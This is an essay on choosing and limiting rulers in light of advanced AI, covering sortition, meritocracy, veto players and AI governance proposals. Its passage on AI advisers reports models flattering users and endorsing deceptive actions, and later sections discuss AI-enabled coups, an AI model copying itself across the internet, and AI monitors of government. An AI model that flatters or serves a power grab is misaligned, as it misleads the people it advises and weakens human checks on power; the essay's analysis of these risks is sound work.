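In one experiment, researchers offered mayors the results of studies that had evaluated policies. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Those mayors' municipalities were later 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

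This is an impressive result for a brief presentation. But reminder letters are cheap and easy to stop, they bring the mayor more revenue, and no industry lobbies against them. Evidence that a profitable AI model is dangerous would meet much more resistance, so the 10 points are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

In experiments for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, development practitioners and researchers to guess how well a programme worked, then showed them the results of studies. People changed their minds more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, so an imprecise estimate moved them nearly as much as a precise one would have. Giving them more detail about the uncertainty helped them take precision more into account.

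Both faults matter for AI. An official who responds more to good news will learn too little from a worrying safety test and too much from a reassuring one. If five of ten tests are worrying and five are reassuring, she will end up more confident than she began. And an official who neglects uncertainty may treat the 10% median from AI Impacts' survey almost as a measurement, although the researchers surveyed disagreed widely.

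Evidence may also fail to reach the people who decide. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models a legislature whose members each have some private information about which policy is best and discuss it behind closed doors before choosing. Under certain conditions, a legislator will misreport what he knows to his colleagues so that they adopt the popular policy, because he would have to answer to voters for an unpopular one. Discussion in secret briefings on dangerous AI models may therefore be less frank than one might hope.

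Officials can lose touch with the public too. *It Takes a Village Election* (Bazzi, Hilmy and colleagues, 2026) compares Indonesian villages where the incumbent leader narrowly lost an election with villages where the incumbent narrowly won. It reports that under new leaders, village officials talked to citizens more and had fewer ties to past or present office-holders, and information about what citizens wanted flowed better. This is an argument for changing leaders now and then, even good ones. The drawback in technical fields is that a newcomer also has to learn how the subject works.

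Congress once had its own experts for such questions at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office wrote long, careful reports on subjects from nuclear war to computer security. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. But a legislator who receives a draft AI law from Anthropic, or hears from the networks that spent millions on the 2026 elections, still has few AI experts to ask who don't work for somebody with a stake in the answer.

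### AI advisers and flattery

AI is increasingly another source of advice for leaders. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. The following month, the US House of Representatives announced that it would start giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but this figure doesn't show whether ministers got better advice.

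An AI adviser can help a busy leader because it is available at any hour, can explain a technical paper in plain words and has no career to protect by hiding bad news. The last advantage matters because human advisers often tell superiors what they want to hear. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in 1993 that this can happen even when the superior wants the truth. If a boss judges subordinates partly by whether their findings match her own impressions, they have a reason to guess what she thinks and report that.

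However, AI models flatter people too. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users so much that it praised plainly bad ideas. Later that year, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, talking to a flattering model made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. Participants also trusted the flattering model more. They weren't politicians, and newer models may flatter less, but there is no obvious reason politicians would be immune.

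The damage comes mainly from false confidence. Suppose a leader is 60% sure that a plan is good. If an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time approves of it, she should become 86% sure. A flatterer approves of every good plan and also of three bad plans in four, so his approval should make her only 67% sure. If she mistakes the flatterer for the honest adviser, she will go ahead with much more confidence than she should have. (The flatterer's rare objections, on the other hand, are worth a great deal, because in this example he never objects to a good plan.)

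Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kauk got similar answers from them about extinction, which suggests that they may not. A leader would learn more by hiding her own view, asking for the best case against the plan, and sometimes submitting a plan she knows is bad to see whether the adviser objects.

None of these precautions would deal with a conflict of interest. A president who asks an AI model how strictly to regulate AI companies is consulting a product of one of those companies. This is a problem even if the company has not tampered with the model, because the company chose the training methods and its staff may sincerely share its view of the rules. A minister would not rely on a bank's analyst for advice on banking law without asking somebody else. Leaders who consult an AI model about AI regulation also need to ask a person or institution with enough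 technical knowledge to disagree with it.

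## Choosing rulers by lot, by examination or by appointment

Elections contribute to several of the problems described so far. They tempt leaders to do what is popular instead of what is right, and they give rich donors campaigns to fund. Since ancient times, philosophers have proposed other ways of choosing rulers, and some states have used them.

Any alternative needs to raise the average quality of rulers and let a society get rid of bad ones. In the invented numbers used earlier, a good ruler had a good successor 8 times in 10 and a bad ruler had one 3 times in 10, so rulers were good 60% of the time in the long run. Suppose that under another method a good ruler has a good successor 9 times in 10, but bad rulers are so hard to remove that only 1 in 20 has a good successor. A country that starts with a good ruler is more likely to have a good one under this method for the first five changes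 of ruler, and less likely from the sixth onwards. A country that starts with a bad ruler is less likely to have a good one from the first change. In the long run, both countries have good rulers only a third of the time.

### Plato's trained rulers

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato proposed rule by philosophers who had trained for it most of their lives. Their teachers would choose the ablest young men and women at about 20, who would then study mathematics for ten years. The best would then study philosophical argument for five years and spend the next fifteen in military commands and other junior posts. At 50, those who had passed every test would begin taking turns to rule. They would own no private property and have no families of their own, so that they could not use office to enrich themselves or their children.

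Thirty years of tests would probably exclude most foolish or lazy people. The tests would be worse at excluding clever people who wanted power for its own sake, because those people would have a strong reason to behave well until they got it.

Plato included no procedure for removing a ruler who turned out badly. The classic objection is a question from the Roman poet Juvenal's satire about husbands who hire guards to watch their wives: "Who will guard the guards themselves?" If the rulers pick and train their successors, a corrupt generation will pick people like itself. Plato himself expected his city to decay eventually, because the rulers would misjudge which couples should have children and when, and unfit people would inherit power. Popper concluded in 1945 that we should start by asking how institutions can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule.

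### Lots in Athens and Venice

Choosing office-holders by lot is called sortition. Athens chose its Council of 500 and its magistrates this way from 462 to 322 BC, according to *Sortition* (Procaccia, 2025). Male citizens over 30 could volunteer for the council, which prepared business for an assembly open to all male citizens. Members served one-year terms, and nobody could serve more than two.

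The Athenians also checked the officials they chose by lot. Before a man took office, he had to answer questions about his conduct, such as whether he treated his parents well. Citizens voted about ten times a year on whether the magistrates were doing their jobs properly, and they could suspend a magistrate and put him on trial. Auditors checked each magistrate's accounts when he left office.

The Athenians also elected their generals, and could re-elect them indefinitely, because an incompetent general might lose a war in a single battle. But they could be too quick to remove people. In 406 BC they executed six generals who had just won a sea battle but had failed to rescue sailors from the wrecked ships, and they soon regretted it.

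Venice combined lots with votes to choose its doge, the head of state. From 1268, officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then reduced them to 9 by a second lot. Those 9 elected 40 people, who were reduced by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were reduced by lot to 9. The 9 elected 45, who were reduced by lot to 11. The 11 elected 41, who chose the doge by at least 25 votes.

The procedure was meant to make bribery and plotting difficult, because nobody could know in advance who the 41 would be. The computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann analysed it in 2007 and found that it made popular candidates more likely to win, gave minorities some chance and offered some resistance to corruption. Venice used the procedure until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. But only nobles could take part, and the doge served for life. Venice limited the damage a bad doge could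 do by restricting the office with rules and by choosing old men, who reigned for about seven years on average.

### Legislatures chosen by lot

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) proposes replacing the US Congress with thirty legislatures chosen by lot, each responsible for one subject, such as health or immigration. Each would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with a third leaving every year. Any adult citizen could be drawn and could refuse, but pay of around $500,000 a year would persuade many to accept. Members would hear from experts and activists, consult the public, then draft laws and vote on them. They would lose their salary for making forbidden contact with interested parties, or for taking money from them before or after serving.

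Guerrero argues that elections fail because voters don't know enough about what their representative has done, or whether it was good for them, to hold her to account. She is then free to serve powerful interests instead. The AI networks' advertising in 2026 fits this description well, since most of it didn't mention AI. Without campaigns, the networks would have had no candidates to promote.

Leiden University's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) describes the political scientist Hélène Landemore's proposal to replace professional lawmakers with citizens chosen in "civic lotteries". She argues that elections attract people who want power, while citizens who take turns making laws have less reason to build a career by pleasing lobbyists. She also argues that a more varied group is better at solving problems.

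By design, a lottery produces legislators of average ability. Sweden, whose members of parliament are well above average, would lose that advantage if it chose its parliament by lot. But a large group can judge better than its individual members, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. If 301 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 4% of the time.

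The quality of the briefing is therefore crucial. Suppose that one briefing in five is misleading enough to cut each member's chance of being right from 55% to 45%. Across all briefings, the majority will then be right only about 78% of the time, and adding more members will hardly help, because all members hear the same briefing.

A big group chosen by lot is also a good defence against dangerous individuals. If 5% of people are dangerous, a legislature of 300 will have about 15 of them, and the other members can outvote them. A lottery for a single president would pick a dangerous person 5% of the time. Lots are therefore much better suited to choosing a legislature than to choosing the president, who currently makes many of the most important American decisions about AI.

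Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, dispute the claim that choosing legislators by lot would reduce the influence of money. Companies would still try to shape public opinion, including the opinions of those later drawn. They could also become known for giving former legislators well-paid jobs. Wanting another term limits how far an elected politician will betray voters, but a legislator chosen by lot leaves on the same day whatever she does. Every member is therefore like a politician serving a last term, and in Brazil, mayors in their last term stole more than those who could run again.

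Guerrero's ban on later payments is meant to prevent this, but Landa and Pevnick think it naive to expect any such rule to prevent it completely. Harsh punishments, like those in Athens, might deter corruption, but they would also deter cautious people from serving, so the members would no longer resemble the public. Newcomers on short terms depend on civil servants, who can delay a policy they dislike until the members have gone. Longer terms, however, give members more time to form relationships with lobbyists and more influence to sell.

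Citizens could criticise or protest against a bad legislature, but they could not vote it out. Landemore answers that assemblies can justify their decisions in public and put their proposals to a referendum. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's later book, also worries that a mass movement for reform would have no party to join and no candidate to elect. She cites John Stuart Mill's view that organised opposition protects a parliament from collective mediocrity.

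Still, a lottery removes bad legislators on schedule. The quality of the present group doesn't affect the next group's chance of being good, as long as the present group can't abolish the lottery. This is an advantage over a system in which bad rulers choose their successors, but it also means that voters can't keep an excellent group.

Few people would ever serve in the national legislatures. Guerrero's book changes the plan to 20 legislatures of 450 members each, but both versions need only 3,000 new national members a year. With about 250 million adults, a person's chance of serving nationally at some point in sixty years is about 1 in 1,400. Greene reports that Guerrero puts the lifetime odds of serving at roughly 12%, so nearly all of that chance must come from the state and local bodies that he would also fill by lot.

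### The French convention on the end of life

No country today chooses its legislature by lot. Governments have instead used lotteries to fill citizens' assemblies, which meet for a limited time on one subject and usually only advise. France's convention on assisted dying, which ran from December 2022 to April 2023, was one of the most influential recent assemblies.

The organisers telephoned people at random and chose a group of about 184 who matched the population by sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. The members met for 27 days over nine weekends. They heard from doctors, lawyers, philosophers, religious leaders and people with experience of other countries' laws, then debated in small groups and as a full group. 76% voted to allow some form of assisted dying.

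President Emmanuel Macron promised an assisted-dying bill, but it lapsed when he dissolved parliament in 2024, and a member of parliament had to revive it. The National Assembly gave it final approval in July 2026 by 291 votes to 241 (KIRO 7's *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*). The law applies to adults in unbearable pain who have a serious and incurable illness in an advanced or terminal stage. Patients must take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to. The Constitutional Council upheld the law with three reservations (La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*), and it was published on August 19 (RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026).

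The convention showed that ordinary people can handle a hard moral question. It probably didn't shift public opinion, since most French people already supported a change, and it may have mattered more by giving politicians the confidence to act. Even with the president's support, the law took more than three years, which would be a long time to wait for a rule about a dangerous AI model.

An assembly also depends on the goodwill of the government that called it. Macron promised to pass on the proposals of an earlier convention, on climate change, "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the convention's members gave the government's response an average grade of about 3 out of 10.

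### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered to take part. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how volunteering skewed the group. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents but 7% of volunteers, while the share with university degrees rose from 44% of respondents to 49% of volunteers. A weighted lottery among the volunteers corrected some of this, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much free time people had or how strongly they felt about AI.

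The members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the survey, 63% of respondents had been very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of the proposals dealt specifically with losing control of it.

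The briefing came largely from the organiser, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL ran the assembly through its AI centre, and a professor from the centre gave the main introduction to AI. The members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. This may be innocent. The members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But an AI company that organised a national assembly could have the same kind of influence with worse motives.

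Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents met over three weekends and received $500 each. They heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employees, because the county wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members complained that they were writing rules for people they hadn't been able to question. Others wanted more time to discuss data centres and the environment, and wrote their own recommendations, which the organisers eventually added as an appendix.

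Recommendations needed the support of 80% of members, and 35 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer residents' emails, and an independent board to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that AI should help employees instead of replacing whole departments got 79%, which would be one vote short if all 29 members voted. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council had agreed in advance to respond to the recommendations, which it received on July 8.

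These assemblies dealt with everyday uses of AI and had no power over its developers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more ambitious council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, which would give the industry a say in what the council learns. The government's AI testing centre would probably vet the briefing, a heavy responsibility for such a small centre.

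### Appointment and promotion

Governments usually fill expert posts by appointment. The UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to a new scientific panel on AI for three-year terms. The UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* says that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. The panel only gives advice. When appointees have power, their quality depends on whoever appoints them, and their removal usually does too.

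Political meritocracy extends this method to rulers. Its best-known defender is the political theorist Daniel A. Bell, author of *The China Model* (2015). Bell accepts elections for local government, where voters know the candidates and the issues are fairly simple. But he thinks national leaders need exceptional ability, social skill and virtue, and that voters judge these poorly. He also thinks voters have little reason to consider foreigners or future generations. He therefore wants officials to rise to the top through examinations and decades of assessment.

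China comes closest to choosing rulers by examination and appointment. Applicants for government jobs take a competitive examination, and the Communist Party then decides whom to promote from county to city to province. Xi Jinping had run two provinces and Shanghai's party organisation before he joined the party's top committee in 2007. He was also the son of a senior revolutionary. Singapore's ruling party seeks out high achievers, interviews them repeatedly and pays ministers over a million Singapore dollars a year, but its candidates still have to win elections.

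Bell's argument depends on whether China promotes its ablest officials, and the evidence conflicts. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces' economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. But the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied the ranking of members of the party's Central Committee from 1982 onwards and found no sign that economic growth helped members rank higher. Ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help.

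In 2015 the economists Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim offered a way to reconcile these results. They counted a provincial leader as connected if he had once worked alongside a member of the party's top committee. Strong economic growth improved the chances of promotion mainly for connected leaders. They suggest that top leaders promote capable subordinates only if they trust them not to become rivals.

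Suppose ten provincial leaders compete for one promotion, and their growth records are as noisy a guide to skill as in Easterly and Pennings's simulations. If the party promotes the leader with the fastest growth over four years, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more skilled than the typical contender. If it considers only the three with the right connections and promotes the one with the fastest growth, the figure is about 0.4. If it chooses by connections alone, and connections are unrelated to skill, the figure is zero. China's leaders may therefore be more capable than they would be under pure patronage, but less capable than they would be under Bell's ideal.

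The Chinese Communist Party was selecting for skill at producing growth, which it could measure. Officials can also fake the numbers, and Liaoning's provincial government admitted in 2017 that it had done so for years. A promotion system can reward terrible conduct if the people at the top want it. James Kung and Shuo Chen found that during the Chinese famine of 1959–61, the provincial leaders with the most to gain from promotion took more grain from the peasants.

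Meritocracy is much worse at removing bad rulers. China's Communist Party can easily dismiss a governor, but nobody outside its leadership can dismiss the leadership. In 2018 China's parliament abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Bell recognises that leaders chosen for their ability may abuse their power, that the hierarchy may become rigid, and that the system is hard to justify to people outside it. Singapore's voters have more influence, although the same party has governed since 1959. After that party's worst election result, in 2011, the government cut ministers' pay by about a third.

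### Votes for people who pass a test

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which would keep elections but give more power to knowledgeable voters. He argues that citizens have a right not to be governed by an incompetent electorate, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by an ignorant or irrational jury. A country could require voters to pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give extra votes to those who pass. Britain had a mild version until the mid-twentieth century, when many university graduates could cast a second vote for a separate member of parliament.

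Better-informed voters might choose somewhat better leaders, but knowing facts about government isn't the same as judging people well. Voters in Sierra Leone judged well with little schooling. A test would also exclude some groups more than others. If poorer people failed more often, politicians would have less reason to care about them, even if the remaining voters meant well. Brennan replies that a country could correct for this by asking all voters about their background, knowledge and preferences, then estimating statistically what the same public would want if it were better informed.

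Someone would still have to decide what counts as knowledge in an examination for rulers. This would be especially hard for AI, because researchers disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe that examiners could hardly mark any of their answers wrong. Many of the people who know most about AI also work for the companies the government is supposed to regulate.

The people in power would be tempted to write the test to suit themselves. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting, and could decide who had passed. Even a small bias can keep a bad government in power. Suppose that 52% of voters want to remove the government and 48% want to keep it. If the test excludes 15% of the government's opponents and 5% of its supporters, the government wins with about 51% of the remaining vote.

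## Limits on power that work when the leader is bad

Every method of choosing rulers will sometimes choose a bad one, so Popper cared more about limiting the damage than about who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked how a country can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. He thought that people who have lived under a government are in some position to judge it, and that nobody had invented a better procedure, though he didn't think majorities are usually right.

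Popper wanted limits on kind rulers too. *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (Buráň, 2025) quotes his view that a benevolent tyrant is more dangerous than a malevolent one, because the wish to make people happy is dangerous in a ruler. That is hard to believe when the malevolent tyrant is someone like Stalin. Popper made a better argument by imagining a world in which everybody is as good as an angel. The weak would still have no right to protection from the strong, and would owe them gratitude for their kindness. People who lived comfortably on the generosity of whoever controlled advanced AI would be in the same position, and could do nothing if the generosity stopped.

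Madison wrote in *The Federalist No. 51*, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the editors of Founders Online think the evidence favours Madison. The essay's plan for limiting rulers relies on their selfishness. Each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of the others. Each branch also needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use them. Under this plan, a senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity protects the public about as well as one who does it on principle.

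### Who operates the limits

Limits on rulers work only if judges, legislators and soldiers apply them, and a country that keeps getting bad rulers may get bad judges for the same reasons. Choosing who applies the limits then raises the same problem as choosing who rules. Madison saw part of this problem when he worried that a president with an absolute veto over legislation might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

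Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises a harder case, in which voters replace people who believe in democracy with people who don't. Popper admitted that this has happened, and that it may be impossible to write a mistake-proof constitution. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that he called the problem one of institutional design but devoted relatively little thought to the design.

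The objection shows that every constitution needs decent people, but a country with limits on power can manage with less exceptional ones. A leader needs all five qualities of good leadership to govern well, whereas a majority of ordinary legislators may be able to stop a bad measure just by voting no.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players for ordinary laws, though Congress can override the president. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure needs the approval of all three, and that each approves a good measure 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time.

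| Number of bodies | Good measures that pass | Bad measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% |

Each of these bodies is a poor judge that approves half of the bad measures put to it. But requiring approval from three of them stops seven in eight bad measures and lets through nearly three quarters of the good ones.

Adding a veto can do more harm than good. Suppose that good and bad proposals are equally common and matter equally. A third body with a veto is then worth having, because it stops 12.5 of every 100 bad proposals and only about 8 of every 100 good ones. A fourth would stop about 6 more bad proposals but 7 more good ones, so it is not worth adding. But if a bad proposal does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, even a seventh body is worth adding. The possibility of lock-in is therefore a strong argument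 for extra vetoes over the few decisions that nobody could reverse.

The calculation assumes that the bodies are independent, meaning that one body's approval of a bad measure makes the next body no more likely to approve it. If all three always vote alike, they act as a single body, and half of the bad measures pass. If they vote alike half the time and independently the rest, about 31% pass. This could happen if one party controlled all three bodies in half of the years. The political scientist George Tsebelis, whose work made the term "veto player" standard, argued similarly that a second chamber with the same preferences as the first adds no further check.

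Bodies can lose their independence in less visible ways, such as relying on the same secret briefing or putting their questions to the same AI model. Madison's rule about appointments is meant to prevent one source of dependence. He allowed an exception for judges, partly because the work needs special skills and partly because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever granted it. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to order President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. Nixon had appointed three of the eight judges. He resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

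### Getting a bad ruler out

A ruler can try again after a defeat. Suppose a bad measure needs the approval of three bodies and has a 12.5% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the bodies consider it afresh each time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Real bodies remember their earlier decisions, so the true figure is probably lower. Vetoes therefore work best when a bad ruler also has limited time to keep trying.

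Fixed terms limit a bad leader's power without anybody having to prove misconduct, but they too depend on people who will insist on them. The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of presidents worldwide who had reached their term limit since 2000 had tried to stay longer. Public resistance defeated most of those who failed, and courts did much less to stop them.

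Removing a leader during a term is quicker but usually harder. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister by a simple majority. To remove an American president, a majority of the House must impeach and two thirds of the Senate must convict. The Senate has never convicted a president. The 56 Democrats in the new Senate would need 11 Republicans to join them to convict.

All these limits depend on officials who carry out lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. A court has no soldiers of its own, so its rulings bind a president only if the people who work for him obey them. This was tested in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed over fences to get in, and within about three hours 190 of the 300 had voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered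 him to drag the legislators out, which the soldiers never did. The assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after the declaration, with four votes more than it needed, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. The court partly credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

### What limits cost

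The same limits also block good leaders. With three vetoes, a good measure fails 27% of the time at the first attempt. A second attempt raises its chance of passing from 73% to 93%, while a bad measure's chance rises only to 23%. Trying again therefore helps good measures more than bad ones, but an emergency may leave no time for it. If an AI model were copying itself across the internet, a president who had to wait for two chambers and a court to approve a wise order might act too late.

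The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, an official with nearly unlimited power to deal with a particular crisis, who had to step down within six months. Dictators respected the limit for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar took it for life. A modern government could copy the time limit by letting a president halt an AI model at once, but only for a few weeks unless a judge or the legislature agreed to an extension. The order would have to expire automatically, since requiring a vote to end the emergency would favor a ruler who wants to prolong it.

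Vetoes also protect the status quo, so they can stop a leader from doing something reckless but can't make a negligent leader act. If the main danger from AI is that companies will build it carelessly while the government does nothing, adding veto players makes it harder to pass the rules that would help. This is a serious gap in Popper's approach, because a ruler can also do too much damage by neglect.

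Dividing power can also make rulers harder to dismiss. Popper opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalition governments, in which each party can blame the others and voters don't know whom to punish. He preferred two big parties, with election day as a "Day of Judgment". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he overlooked how often American voters face the same confusion, because one party rarely holds the presidency and both houses of Congress. From January 2027 a Republican president and a Democratic Congress will be able to blame each other for any AI accident.

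Power can also be too weak. *Never Ask Who Should Rule* (1989), a study of Popper's political theory, gives relations between countries as the best example, because war between them comes from the lack of any ruler, not from a ruler's abuse of power.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Yoon failed partly because he needed soldiers. Rulers have also needed clerks to run the state, taxpayers to fund it and workers to produce wealth, and this dependence has given ordinary people some power even where they had no vote.

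Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that automation could end this dependence. On the account he follows, European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest that would endanger them and stop production. They also paid for schools and hospitals because they needed healthy, educated workers.

To show how the dependence could end, he imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profit to pay for food, cooks and gardeners. The state taxes the company's profits, the workers' wages and the family's purchases. Suppose the family converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and run its household. The family lives just as well, but it employs nobody and sells nothing, so the state has no transactions to tax. Even a feudal lord depended more on other people, because he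 needed a steward, a blacksmith and many others to run his estate.

Carvalho calls this a tail risk and admits that the exercise is speculative. Part of the risk depends on a few companies controlling the best AI. Cheap AI that anybody could run would weaken those companies, but he thinks it would not restore the elite's need for workers.

The closest evidence comes from oil, which also gives a government income without many workers or taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, though later researchers have disputed whether oil is the cause. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. If AI works similarly, it matters a great deal whether a country strengthens its limits on power before automation or tries to add them afterwards.

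Automation could weaken the limits inside government before it replaces the whole workforce. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, that a small group might seize power by using AI to do work that used to require many people's cooperation. They worried most about AI systems loyal to particular individuals, perhaps secretly, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

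Replacing officials with AI systems that always obey can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance that the order succeeds rises to 81%.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* notes that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to check an executive that acts at the speed of AI. Protest may also become harder. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that unrest then declined.

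### Rules, access and AI that obeys the law

Legislators could start by limiting what governments may do with AI. They wrote many existing laws on the assumption that surveillance is expensive. A police force that needs several officers to follow one suspect can't follow everybody, whatever the law allows, but one with enough cameras and AI might be able to. New laws could restrict mass surveillance and automated decisions about people's rights, and require officials to keep records that a court can inspect.

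Such rules need someone who can check compliance. *It's 2030* recommends giving strong AI models to the people who oversee government, including journalists. An AI monitor could read every document in an agency, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing among millions of harmless pages. The overseers could then erase the monitor's memory, so showing it secrets would be safer than showing them to a human inspector. This seems one of the more promising proposals, because it uses AI to strengthen an existing limit. But the overseers would have to choose their own model, because they would no longer be independent of the executive if it supplied the model.

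Another proposal is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as a good official should. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out a version in 2025 called "law-following AI". In the example with 20 officials, suppose that copies of one AI model replace all of them. The copies will probably all obey or all refuse. If the model refuses unlawful orders 99% of the time, such an order succeeds only 1% of the time, making the model a much better safeguard than the human officials. But if somebody secretly alters the model to obey, the order always succeeds. A government that relied on this safeguard would need several outside bodies able to inspect the model, and ideally would use models from different developers.

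*It's 2030* argues against relying on an AI's good character to prevent a seizure of power. An AI in a secret facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not know that its task is part of a plot. Armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press developers to supply models that seldom refuse. The essay also opposes AI that leaks secrets when it disapproves of a policy, because nobody elected the AI or its makers to decide. These are good reasons not to let AI systems act as whistleblowers, but weaker reasons not to let them refuse, because refusal requires less knowledge of the wider situation and leaves the decision with humans, who can still do the job themselves or go to court.

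AI that follows the law offers no protection once a ruler controls the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, and much of what the government did afterward was formally legal. Law-following AI would therefore support independent courts and legislatures but could not replace them.

Carvalho wants to limit private power as well. Competition authorities usually ask whether a merger will raise prices. He wants them to also ask how much of the economy one person controls, which is closer to the purpose of America's first federal antitrust law, passed in 1890. In his example, somebody buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those ten buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The first buyer then controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a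 claim to only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lot, because he expects AI to supply expertise and thinks legislators who share ordinary people's interests will be scarcer.

### One guarded project or many developers

These safeguards mostly spread power out, while many proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would concentrate it. Supporters of central control argue that a very capable model in the wrong hands could help somebody make a biological weapon, and that a model is easy to steal because it is only a large set of numbers. Carvalho cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that leading AI companies will need the kind of security that only a state can provide. A single project could also slow down without the risk that a rival would overtake it.

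*It's 2030* argues for wide access, with restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. It argues that if an AI system is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. A public model's millions of users might also spot failures that may go unnoticed in a closed project. The essay's author has ties to OpenAI, which earns money from wide access, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is more convincing for hacking, where the same AI can help defenders repair their software, than for biology, where the essay expresses less confidence that defenders have the advantage and treats restrictions as a way to buy time.

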